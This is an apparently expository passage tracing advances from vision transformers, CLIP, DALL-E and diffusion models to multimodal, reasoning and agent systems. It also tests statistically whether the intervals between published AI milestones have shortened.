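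Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training data. That data came largely from the web, so it could also have included test questions. The team checked for this, found little effect on most benchmarks, and withheld or flagged the results that looked doubtful.

GPT-3 established the practice of giving one model many tasks in plain language. The multimodal models in the sixth step of the ladder depend on this practice, though GPT-3 has no entry of its own among the six steps.

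### Images as sequences

Attention works on any list of vectors, but a photograph has too many pixels for each to be a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 50,000, so a single attention head would need to compute 2.5 billion attention scores. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches and about 38,000 scores. A learned layer turns the 768 numbers in each patch (256 pixels in three colours) into one vector, and a nearly standard transformer processes these vectors.

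The largest of these vision transformers classified 88.55% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess. The best convolutional network of the time reached 88.5% but took 12,300 core-days to train on Google's chips, compared with 2,500 for the transformer. However, the transformer needed far more data than ImageNet offers, and it first trained on 303 million labelled images from an internal Google collection. When Dosovitskiy's team trained transformers on ImageNet alone, the models scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size.

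Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. A transformer has to learn both from examples. With enough examples, this was no longer a disadvantage, and image and text models could share one architecture. Photographs and sentences could both be represented as sequences of vectors, so a single network could process both.

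### CLIP

An ImageNet classifier can only assign pictures to 1,000 fixed categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced these categories with captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained a pair of networks called CLIP. One network turns pictures into vectors and the other turns texts into vectors of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and texts close together.

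In contrastive training, each step takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and calculates the similarity of every picture to every caption. Of these N² combinations, N are correct. The loss treats each picture as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and each caption as a question with the N pictures as options. Suppose a picture's similarity is 3 to the correct caption and 1 and 0 to two others. Softmax gives the correct caption a probability of 0.84, and the loss for that picture is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion combinations per step.

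Radford's team had first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories only a third as fast as a network that predicted the caption's words in no particular order. Matching whole captions to pictures was another four times as efficient, because it didn't require predicting the exact wording, which varies widely between captions.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. It matched the original 50-layer ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet, about 76%, without using any of ImageNet's training labels. A 2017 attempt to do the same had reached 11.5%. CLIP's advance was more in flexibility than in accuracy, since the best systems with labelled training data had already reached 88.4%.

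### DALL-E and pictures as tokens

DALL-E applied GPT-3's next-token prediction to images. Ramesh and colleagues first trained a network to compress a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192, and to rebuild the image from those tokens. They then trained a 12-billion-weight transformer on 250 million captioned images. The caption takes up to 256 tokens and the image 1,024, and the transformer predicts the whole sequence one token at a time. To generate a new image, it starts with a caption and predicts the image tokens that follow.

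People judged DALL-E's pictures more realistic than those of an earlier system, DF-GAN, in 90% of comparisons, and a better match to the caption in 93%. A contrastive model like CLIP had picked each of DALL-E's pictures as the best of 512 attempts at the caption. DALL-E was also inconsistent. When prompted for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put the sweater on both animals.

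Predicting a picture token by token is slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, gives the example of a single image taking 30 seconds on a graphics card. Compression also loses fine detail such as the texture of fur. The next systems mostly took another approach.

### Diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this method, which dates from 2015, could produce pictures of high quality. Training starts with a real image and adds random noise according to

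x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and t is a step number from 1 to 1,000. The quantity ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so x₁ is almost the original image and x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and its task is to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

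where ε_θ is the network's output. For a single pixel, suppose x₀ is 0.8, the noise is 0.5 and ā_t is 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network predicts a noise of 0.3, the loss is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. If it predicts 0.5 exactly, simple arithmetic recovers the original: (0.94 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.8.

To generate an image, the computer starts with pure noise, removes a small part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times. A single large step would produce a blurry average of the possible pictures, because almost any picture could lie behind heavy noise. Each small step determines a little more of the picture and makes the next prediction easier.

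The network in this work was a form of U-Net, the medical segmentation network. Its loss was a simplified version of one derived from probability theory. The simplification made the pictures much better but the model slightly worse by the theoretical measure.

### Steering the image with a caption

Text-to-image systems use a caption to guide image generation. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, and cross-attention layers let the denoising network use those vectors as it processes each part of the image. In cross-attention, the queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the caption.

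The caption's influence is often too weak, so most systems amplify it through classifier-free guidance. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, give the formula as

ε̃ = w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z)

where z is the noisy image, c the caption and w the guidance weight. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and the formula exaggerates the difference. If the predictions for a pixel are 0.5 with the caption and 0.3 without it, a weight of 3 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. To make both predictions possible, training leaves out the caption at random, for example 10% of the time.

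A higher weight makes the picture match its caption better but also produces garish, unnatural colours. Saharia and colleagues traced the colours to pixel values outside the range of the training images. They rescaled the values at every step, which made larger weights usable.

### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

The best-known diffusion systems of 2022 differ mainly in how they represent the caption and the image. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) presented DALL-E 2, which uses CLIP. One model turns the caption into the CLIP vector of a matching image, and a diffusion model then generates an image to fit that vector. The generated images vary because many images fit the same vector. But the vector does not reliably link properties to objects, so DALL-E 2 struggled with prompts such as "a red cube on top of a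 blue cube" and garbled the writing on signs.

Imagen, developed by Saharia and colleagues at Google, encodes the caption with T5, a language model trained only on text. Using a larger language model improved the images more than using a larger diffusion model did. Both Imagen and DALL-E 2 first generate an image of 64 × 64 pixels, which further diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 × 1,024.

Stable Diffusion uses the method from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end. In its usual configuration, compression reduces a 512 × 512 pixel image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. The smaller size made the model practical to run on a home computer, and its developers released the weights to the public.

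### What FID measures and misses

Researchers compared these systems by Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. The calculation runs a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an ImageNet classifier and records the numbers in one of its last layers, called features. It then compares the averages and the spread of these features. For a single feature, the formula is

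FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

with μ for the average, σ for the standard deviation, and r and g for real and generated pictures. If the real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones 6 and 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The full version uses 2,048 features and also takes account of how they vary together. A model that drew the same excellent picture every time would score badly, because its spread would be zero.

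The usual test uses captions from COCO, a photograph collection also used as a detection benchmark. None of the systems below trained on COCO's captions. GLIDE was OpenAI's 2021 diffusion model. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) is the source of the score for Parti, a Google system.

| System | Year | Method | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2021 | Token prediction | about 28, or 17.9 |
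| GLIDE | 2021 | Diffusion | 12.2 |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | Diffusion from a CLIP vector | 10.4 |
| Imagen | 2022 | Diffusion with a language model | 7.3 |
| Parti | 2022 | Token prediction | 7.2 |

The scores fell quickly, but they are a poor guide to the size of the improvement. DALL-E has two values because OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 gives about 28 and Google's on Imagen gives 17.89, so Imagen cut the score by either 74% or 59%. DALL-E's rank also depends on whether the pictures are blurred. On unblurred pictures, it came within two points of the best earlier system. When Ramesh's team slightly blurred both the real and the generated pictures, DALL-E led by about six points, because the blur hid the fine detail that its compression had lost.

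FID does not always match human judgments either. DALL-E 2 has a better FID score than GLIDE, but in direct comparisons people judged DALL-E 2's picture more realistic 48.9% of the time and a better match to the caption 45.3% of the time. They did find its pictures more varied in 70.5% of comparisons, and FID rewards variety.

FID also ignores the captions, so it would stay the same if the generated pictures were shuffled and each was paired with the wrong caption. Researchers therefore report a separate score for how well the picture matches the text, often using CLIP, although CLIP is bad at counting objects. Strong guidance improves the match but worsens FID, so both teams used weak guidance for the scores in the table.

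Saharia and colleagues added a more direct test, in which people saw a real photograph beside an Imagen picture and chose the more realistic one. They chose the Imagen picture 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% when the images showed no people, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. When people rated how well each image matched its caption, Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 and the real photographs scored 91.9. But the captions, which came from COCO, describe ordinary scenes, and COCO hardly separated the better systems, so the team built a harder set of 200 prompts.

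Parti predicts image tokens, as DALL-E did, and it matched Imagen's score within weeks, so diffusion may not have been the decisive advance. Both Parti and Imagen were built at a much larger scale than the systems of a few years before, and scale may explain as much of the progress as the choice of method.

### Language models that accept images

CLIP can match pictures to text and DALL-E can draw pictures from text, but neither can write an answer to a question about a photograph. DeepMind's Flamingo, published in April 2022, does this by connecting an image encoder with CLIP-style training to an already trained language model with 70 billion weights, leaving the weights of both unchanged. A small new network condenses each picture into 64 vectors, and new cross-attention layers inside the language model let it use those vectors when generating text. Each new layer has a gate that starts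 at zero, so at the start of training the language model behaves as it did before, and visual information enters gradually.

Flamingo applied few-shot prompting to images. A prompt can contain several example photographs, each with a question and answer, followed by a new photograph and question. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks.

LLaVA, an open model that university and Microsoft researchers released in 2023, has a simpler design. One learned layer converts the vector for each image patch into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors go into the same sequence as the question, and the language model processes them like any other tokens.

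OpenAI has not published how GPT-4 takes in images, so it is only a guess that it works in a similar way. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, GPT-4 scored 77.2% without any examples. Flamingo had scored 67.6% with 32 examples, and Google's PaLI, the best system fine-tuned for the task, had scored 84.3%. The sixth step therefore marks a general model that did well at visual questions, though a specialised one still did better.

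The alternative is to train one network on several kinds of data from the start. In December 2023, Google took this approach with Gemini, which it trained on text, images, audio and video together. Gemini's largest version scored 77.8% on VQAv2, barely above GPT-4's score. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether joint training helps with still images.

The advantage is clearer for speech. In ChatGPT's earlier voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model received only the transcript, which left out tone of voice and background sounds. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, handles text, images and sound in one network. OpenAI reported that it responded to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the earlier voice mode with GPT-4. In March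 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, using token prediction as the first DALL-E had.

### Reasoning models and agents

Longer ladders usually add reasoning models and agents above the sixth step. Reasoning models grew out of a prompting technique. As *Dive into Deep Learning* describes, researchers found in 2022 that language models solve more mathematical and logical problems if the examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, or if the prompt adds "Let's think step by step". Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps serve as working memory and let the model do more computation before it answers.

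OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is a reasoning model, which means it learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of steps before answering. OpenAI did not publish the details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described such a method for its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. If two of eight attempts are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely, in proportion to these differences.

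The method suits mathematics and programming best, because a computer can check the results. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem.

An agent is a model that acts through other software instead of only replying. An agent that operates a computer works in a loop:

1. The model receives the task and a screenshot.
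2. It writes an action in a fixed format, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type.
3. An ordinary program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.
4. The screenshot joins the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

Other tools work the same way, except that the model issues a web search or a command instead of a click, and receives the output instead of a screenshot. Agents depend on the sixth step because the model has to understand the screenshot, and reasoning helps it plan.

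Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each action succeeds 98% of the time and mistakes can't be corrected, a 50-action task succeeds only 36% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes does better. Anthropic released one of the first general computer-using models in October 2024, and it completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work on which people complete about 72%. Less than a year later, the company reported 61.4% for a newer model on a revised version of the benchmark. By late 2026, the leading models combined image input, long reasoning and tool use in a single system.

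## Choosing the steps and dating them

The people who compile timelines of AI progress decide which advances count as steps and when each one happened, because no official body does. Their choices determine the intervals between steps.

### Four published timelines

Published timelines overlap only partly with the six-step ladder. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) covers AI since 1950 for general readers. Our World in Data illustrates progress in image generation with one picture a year from 2014 to 2022. A volunteer-edited online timeline of machine learning begins with eighteenth-century statistics and lists dozens of discoveries and achievements. Thompson's *Timeline of AI and language models* (2026) concentrates on language and multimodal models released after 2020.

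| Step | World Economic Forum | Our World in Data, image series | Volunteer-edited timeline | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | AlexNet, 2012 | – | AlexNet, 2012 | – |
| Object detection and segmentation | – | – | – | – |
| Deep reinforcement learning | – | – | AlphaGo, 2016 | – |
| Transformer | – | – | 2017 | August 2017 |
| Text-to-image generation | – | DALL-E, 2021 | – | – |
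| Multimodal models | – | – | GPT-4, 2023 | Alibaba's M6, 2021; GPT-4, 2023 |
| Other entries, 2013 to 2018 | None | One image generator a year from 2014 | Word embeddings, face recognition, protein folding | Three language models in 2018 |

None of the four has an entry for object detection, and only one has an entry for deep reinforcement learning.

The World Economic Forum's list of AI milestones goes straight from AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Starting in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, its entries are 15, 7 and 1 years apart, and the heading of the last group refers to AI's accelerating evolution. Adding AlphaGo (2016) and the transformer (2017) changes the gaps to 15, 4, 1, 2 and 1 years, which no longer shrink steadily. The early entries, at 1950, 1956, 1958 and 1960, are also close together. The descriptions need checking too.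 According to the list, AlexNet recognised objects at a level very close to humans, but its error rate was about three times the usual human figure.

The pictures in the Our World in Data series are spaced one year apart by design, so any acceleration has to appear in the pictures themselves rather than in the intervals between them. They progress from a pixelated black-and-white face in 2014 to faces that were hard to tell from photographs in 2017, and then to elaborate scenes generated from a caption in 2022.

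Thompson's list grows from three entries in 2018 to 15 in 2021 and 23 in 2025. The growth partly reflects his focus on recent models and the larger number of companies releasing them. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT releases up to GPT-4, with gaps of 8, 15, 20 and 14 months. Counting only whole version numbers and continuing to GPT-5 gives gaps of 8, 15, 34 and 29 months. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 after three months, and GPT-5.2 came a month later. The apparent pace depends heavily on whether a point release counts as a step.

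Developers also influence the selection. OpenAI filed its DALL-E announcement under "Milestone" and called GPT-4 its "latest milestone" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

### Three rules for dating a step

There are at least three reasonable ways to date a step:

- First demonstration: the earliest system that performed the task or used the method at all, however badly.
- Credited breakthrough: the work that historians and researchers usually name as the turning point.
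- Public use: the date when people outside the laboratory could use the result.

| Step | First demonstration | Credited breakthrough | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Gradual |
| Object detection and segmentation | Early 1990s | R-CNN, 2013, or Faster R-CNN, 2015 | Gradual |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 1992 | DQN, 2013, or AlphaGo, 2016 | No clear date |
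| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | October 2019 |
| Text-to-image generation | November 2015 | DALL-E, 2021, or DALL-E 2, 2022 | July 2022 |
| Multimodal models | June 2011 | GPT-4, 2023 | After March 2023 |

Under the first-demonstration rule, the last three steps run backwards, with multimodal models first, then text-to-image generation and finally the transformer.

### Precursors

The early dates for vision come from convolutional networks much smaller than AlexNet. Girshick and colleagues trace the idea to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a layered network that lacked a supervised training method. Yann LeCun's team then showed that gradient descent could train such networks, and in 1989 applied them to handwritten digits. By the time of R-CNN, researchers had been using convolutional networks for at least two decades to detect faces and pedestrians.

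On the 200 object classes of the 2013 ImageNet detection contest, R-CNN had a mean average precision of 31.4%, while OverFeat, the best other system, had 24.3%. Most of R-CNN's rivals also used convolutional networks, so it stood out for its margin. The breakthrough rule therefore requires judging how big an improvement has to be.

The earliest candidate for deep reinforcement learning is the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Its network had only one hidden layer between input and output, so it was hardly deep. Mnih and colleagues call its play superhuman, but the World Economic Forum places it just below the top players of its time. Attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Dating this step to TD-Gammon, in 1992, would suggest that the field had a general method 20 years before it did.

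Neural fitted Q-learning was a closer precursor to DQN. It had already learned simple real-world control tasks from images, but unlike DQN, it needed a separate network to compress the images first.

Text-to-image generation dates back to 2015. That November, in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues (2015) presented a network that drew small pictures patch by patch while giving different weights to the words of a caption. They trained it on 82,783 captioned photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Given the caption "A stop sign is flying in blue skies", it produced a recognisable picture of a scene it had never seen.

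To test whether the network used the words, the researchers changed them one at a time. It could draw red, green and blue school buses, although every bus described as a school bus in its training data was yellow. But when they replaced "cat" with "dog", it drew an animal shape that could have been either. The pictures were also blurry, so a second network had to sharpen them. DALL-E trained on about 3,000 times as many images and produced pictures with 64 times as many pixels. Mansimov and colleagues had demonstrated the task, but their results were far too poor for most practical uses.

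The 2011 date for multimodal learning is also correct, but that work trained a network on the sound of speech and video of the speaker's lips, not on pictures and text. Jiquan Ngiam and colleagues presented it in June 2011 in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, a conference paper with the same title as the 2023 book. A workshop version of the paper reports that the researchers trained a classifier on the sound of spoken digits from zero to nine and then tested it on silent video. It identified 29.4% of the digits, where guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something common to sound and lip movement.

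*Multimodal Learning with Deep Belief Nets* (2012) followed with a deep network that combined images with text, and it cites a simpler joint model from 2005. Language models that accept images came in the 2020s. DeepMind's Flamingo appeared in April 2022, and Microsoft released Kosmos-1 a few weeks before GPT-4, according to The Conversation's *Evolution not revolution*. The first demonstration of a multimodal model therefore dates to 2005, 2011, 2012 or 2022, depending on which combination of data the term covers.

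The transformer's date also depends on what counts as the step. Attention already helped translation networks in 2014, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that a few earlier systems used it without a recurrent network. To their knowledge, their 2017 model was the first to convert one sequence into another using only attention. If the step is attention itself, its date moves back to 2014, before text-to-image generation.

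### When the public got access

The public-use rule works poorly for the first three steps, which have no single public launch date. Image recognition spread gradually through products such as phone photo albums. Hardly anyone used AlphaGo, although millions of people heard about it.

The transformer is easier to date. Thompson lists October 2019 as the month when Google began using BERT, a transformer language model, in its search engine. A reasonable date for text-to-image generation is 20 July 2022, when OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million users were creating over two million images a day by September.

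GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). It has a place on the ladder because it can take images as input, but OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, described image input as a research preview that was not yet publicly available.

Dating milestones by public use can shorten the intervals between them even when breakthroughs come at the same rate. The transformer took 28 months to go from paper to Google's search engine. Text-to-image generation took 18 months from the announcement of DALL-E to the DALL-E 2 beta. The two breakthroughs were 43 months apart, but they reached the public 33 months apart because the second delay was ten months shorter. A timeline of public releases therefore reflects both the pace of research and the speed at which companies turn research into products.

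### Two sets of breakthrough dates

Even under the breakthrough rule, three of the six steps have more than one good candidate. The early set below uses the first work to attract wide attention. The late set replaces R-CNN, DQN and DALL-E with systems that performed much better or solved a harder problem.

| Step | Early set | Months since previous step | Late set | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
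| Image classifiers | AlexNet, October 2012 | – | AlexNet, October 2012 | – |
| Object detection and segmentation | R-CNN, November 2013 | 13 | Faster R-CNN, June 2015 | 32 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | DQN, December 2013 | 1 | AlphaGo, March 2016 | 9 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 42 | June 2017 | 15 |
| Text-to-image generation | DALL-E, January 2021 | 43 | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | 58 |
| Multimodal models | GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 |

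Both sets divide 125 months into five intervals, so the average interval in each is 25 months. The average depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of steps. Changing the dates in between makes some intervals longer and others shorter.

Dating a step later lengthens the interval before it and shortens the interval after it by the same amount. Replacing DALL-E with DALL-E 2 moves the fifth step 15 months later. The interval before text-to-image generation grows from 43 to 58 months, and the interval before multimodal models falls from 26 to 11. A reader who uses the late set of milestones could conclude that progress sped up dramatically after 2022, although the history is the same.

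The three replacements are independent, so there are eight possible ladders. In all eight, the interval between the transformer and text-to-image generation is longer than the interval just before it, so no ladder has intervals that shrink at every step. Checking for a weaker trend would require a statistical test.

The late set is also not entirely consistent. It replaces R-CNN with a much stronger successor. By the same rule, ResNet, which passed the usual figure for human accuracy on ImageNet in December 2015, could replace AlexNet. Image classification would then come six months after object detection.

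Most of these dates are accurate to within a month or two, but they depend on which event marks a step. The date for AlexNet is the workshop on the 2012 contest, and its paper followed in December. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, its paper appeared in January 2016, and it beat Lee Sedol in March. Thompson dates the transformer to August 2017, two months after the paper.

OpenAI's records differ slightly on dates. The announcement *DALL·E* (2021) is dated 5 January, but a list the company published in 2022 puts it in December 2020. The list also puts the DALL-E 2 paper in March 2022, though the announcement came on 6 April, and the beta in June instead of July.

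An error of two months hardly matters for an interval of 43 months, but it is twice the length of the one-month interval between R-CNN and DQN, which is essentially the time between two teams posting their papers online.

### Tasks, methods and architectures

The ladder mixes tasks, methods and an architecture, and people date these differently. They usually date a task from when a system first did it well, but they date an architecture from its design, which may come years before its most important applications.

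The choice of steps strongly affects the intervals between them. If the early set includes GPT-3, published in May 2020, instead of the transformer that made it possible, the intervals become 13, 1, 77, 8 and 26 months. The gap before this step grows from 42 months to 77, and the gap after it shrinks from 43 months to 8.

Another option is to keep only the steps that are tasks. Without deep reinforcement learning and the transformer, the early set has four steps, with gaps of 13, 86 and 26 months. The 86-month gap would suggest that little happened between 2013 and 2021, even though AlphaGo, the transformer and GPT-3 all appeared in that period.

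### Parallel work in single file

A ladder also puts parallel work, such as R-CNN and DQN, into a single sequence. In the early set, only two of the five intervals, AlexNet to R-CNN and the transformer to DALL-E, link a step to one that built directly on it. The other three do not measure how long it took to get from one idea to the next. Nothing published suggests, for example, that GPT-4 builds on DALL-E.

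A diagram with branches would be more accurate than the six-step ladder, and some of the branches would join. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a system that captions pictures, and they credit machine translation and object detection as inspirations. The system used attention, which came from translation, to link language to vision in February 2015, more than two years before the transformer. The ladder omits it, although the system turned images into text eight years before GPT-4.

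In a branching history, each line of work has its own intervals. AlphaGo came 27 months after DQN, for example, but on the early ladder the interval after DQN ends with an unrelated translation paper.

### Missing steps

The six steps leave out several advances that could reasonably have been included. Deep learning had already brought breakthroughs in speech recognition by 2013, according to Mnih and colleagues. Neural machine translation gained attention in September 2014. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in 2018. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, won by a wide margin in November 2020, scoring above 90 out of 100 on around two-thirds of the proteins.

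Adding attention-based translation and AlphaFold 2 to the early set gives intervals of 13, 1, 9, 33, 41, 2 and 26 months. The average interval falls from 25 months to about 18, because adding steps between the same two end dates always lowers it. Progress would then look faster without any new evidence about the pace of research.

Adding recent milestones can also make progress appear to accelerate. If only ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is added to the early set, the last three intervals become 43, 22 and 4 months. Lists are likely to include too many recent steps because recent products are easier to remember and nobody yet knows which of them will seem minor in ten years.

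### The case for ladders

Despite these problems, a ladder of milestones can include new kinds of ability that no single benchmark shows, because each benchmark compares systems only on its own task. The fall in ImageNet errors from 2012 to 2015 doesn't show that programs had also learned to play video games, and an image classifier can't be scored on drawing.

The transformer, DALL-E and GPT-4 beat the best earlier systems only narrowly or not at all on some benchmarks of their time.

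DALL-E and GPT-4 stood out for the range of tasks that a single model could do. DALL-E, for instance, could turn a photograph of a cat into a rough sketch when the caption asked for one. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this had previously required systems designed for the purpose, whereas DALL-E acquired the ability as a by-product of its general training. A score for the realism of its pictures doesn't measure this range, but a historian choosing the steps can take it into account.

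Historians still have to judge which changes matter, and they disagree even in hindsight. In 2024, the World Economic Forum included GPT-2 among its landmark moments but not the transformer, the architecture GPT-2 is built on.

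## Whether the intervals between steps have shortened

None of the eight ladders has intervals that shrink at every step, but the intervals could still shrink on average. Testing for that requires knowing what intervals a constant pace would produce, and those would not be equal.

### What a constant pace looks like

The standard model of a constant pace is a Poisson process with a constant rate, in which a new step is equally likely in any month, however recently the last one arrived. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption to be tested. The six-step ladder averages one step every 25 months, which implies about a 4% chance of a new step in any month.

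As Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, explains, the intervals in such a process follow an exponential distribution:

P(interval longer than t) = e^(−t/m)

If steps arrive at random at a constant average rate, with an average interval of 25 months, half of the intervals are shorter than 17 months, 18% are shorter than 5, and 14% are longer than 50. In a run of five intervals, the shortest averages 5 months and the longest 57. The intervals range from 1 to 43 months in the early set and from 9 to 58 in the late set, so chance alone could easily produce this mix of short and long intervals.

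The fall from 58 months to 11 at the end of the late set could be due to chance rather than acceleration. If milestones arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability that an interval is at most a fraction r of the one before it is r/(1 + r), which is 16% for 11/58. A series of five intervals has four consecutive pairs in which such a fall could occur.

Steps in real research can depend on one another, and a new method can set off several at once, so research is not a Poisson process. The model is still a useful standard of comparison because it shows how much the intervals would vary even if the average pace were constant.

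### The Laplace test

Engineers use the Laplace test to find out whether a machine breaks down more often as it ages. The test works equally well for capability steps. If the rate is constant, Lindqvist notes, each event is equally likely to fall at any moment in the period. Their average date is then near the middle of the period. If the rate rises, more events fall late and the average moves past the middle.

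For a ladder, let AlexNet be time 0 and let T₁ to Tₙ be the months from AlexNet to each of the n later steps. The last step marks the end of the period, so only the n − 1 steps before it enter the average:

U = (average of T₁ to Tₙ₋₁ − Tₙ/2) / (Tₙ × √(1/(12(n − 1))))

U is the distance between the average and the middle of the period, divided by the standard deviation the average would have at a constant rate. A positive score points to a rising rate and a negative one to a falling rate. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives 1.645 as the threshold for 95% confidence in a one-sided test of this kind, meaning that a constant rate would produce a score that high about 5% of the time.

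In the early set, the five later steps came 13, 14, 56, 99 and 125 months after AlexNet:

- The average of the first four is (13 + 14 + 56 + 99)/4 = 45.5 months.
- The middle of the period is 125/2 = 62.5 months.
- The standard deviation is 125 × √(1/48) = 18.0 months.
- U = (45.5 − 62.5)/18.0 = −0.94.

In the late set, the steps came 32, 41, 56, 114 and 125 months after the start. The average of the first four is 60.75 months, so U = (60.75 − 62.5)/18.0 = −0.10.

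Neither ladder shows shortening intervals. Intervals in the early set tend to lengthen, because R-CNN and DQN came so soon after AlexNet. The other six combinations of dates score between these two ladders, so all eight scores are negative. Small dating errors hardly matter, since moving one of the four middle steps by two months changes the score by only 0.03. Replacing the transformer with GPT-3 in the early set raises the score only to −0.46.

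The threshold of 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which is an approximation when there are so few events. *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (2021) uses the exact distribution, that of a sum of random numbers between 0 and 1. For four middle steps, the exact threshold is almost the same, at 1.65. If the rate were constant, a ladder would have an 82% chance of scoring at least as high as the early set and a 54% chance of scoring at least as high as the late one.

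Two other tests give the same result. The reverse arrangement test, described by NIST, counts the pairs of intervals in which the later one is longer. Five intervals make ten pairs, so the count averages five if the rate is constant. *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process* (Bain, Engelhardt and Wright, 1983) recommended a test based on logarithms because it was good at detecting several kinds of rising rate. Its statistic is twice the sum of ln(Tₙ/Tᵢ) over the middle steps, which averages 8 for these milestones if the rate is constant.

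| Test | Early set | Late set | Needed to show shortening at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace score | −0.94 | −0.10 | 1.645 or more |
| Pairs with a longer later interval | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 or fewer |
| Logarithm test | 11.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 or less |

Lindqvist cautions that the Laplace test can indicate a trend where none exists if the intervals do not follow an exponential distribution. One remedy is to divide each score by the intervals' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their average), which gives −1.29 and −0.12. Five intervals give only a rough estimate of that coefficient, but the correction doesn't change the sign of either score.

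### How much a six-step ladder could reveal

A test can fail to find a trend because there is none or because there is too little data. If the intervals shrank by 30% each time, to 45, 32, 22, 15 and 11 months, the last would be about a quarter of the first, and most readers would call that a striking acceleration. Yet the Laplace score would be only 1.2, well below the threshold of 1.645. With six steps, each interval would have to be about 41% shorter than the one before to reach the threshold. With eight steps, a steady 30% reduction would exceed it, with a score of 1.8.

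The reverse arrangement test would detect that perfectly regular sequence, because none of the ten pairs has a longer later interval. But real intervals are irregular, which makes the test much less reliable. Bain and colleagues simulated thousands of random sequences to compare how often several tests detect a real trend. When the rate rose in proportion to time and ten events were expected, the Laplace test detected the trend in 59% of sequences. Kendall's tau, which uses the same count of pairs as the reverse arrangement test, detected it in 33%. For a six-step ladder with the same kind of rise, the Laplace test would detect the acceleration only about 29% of the time. NIST also warns that significant results are hard to obtain from few events.

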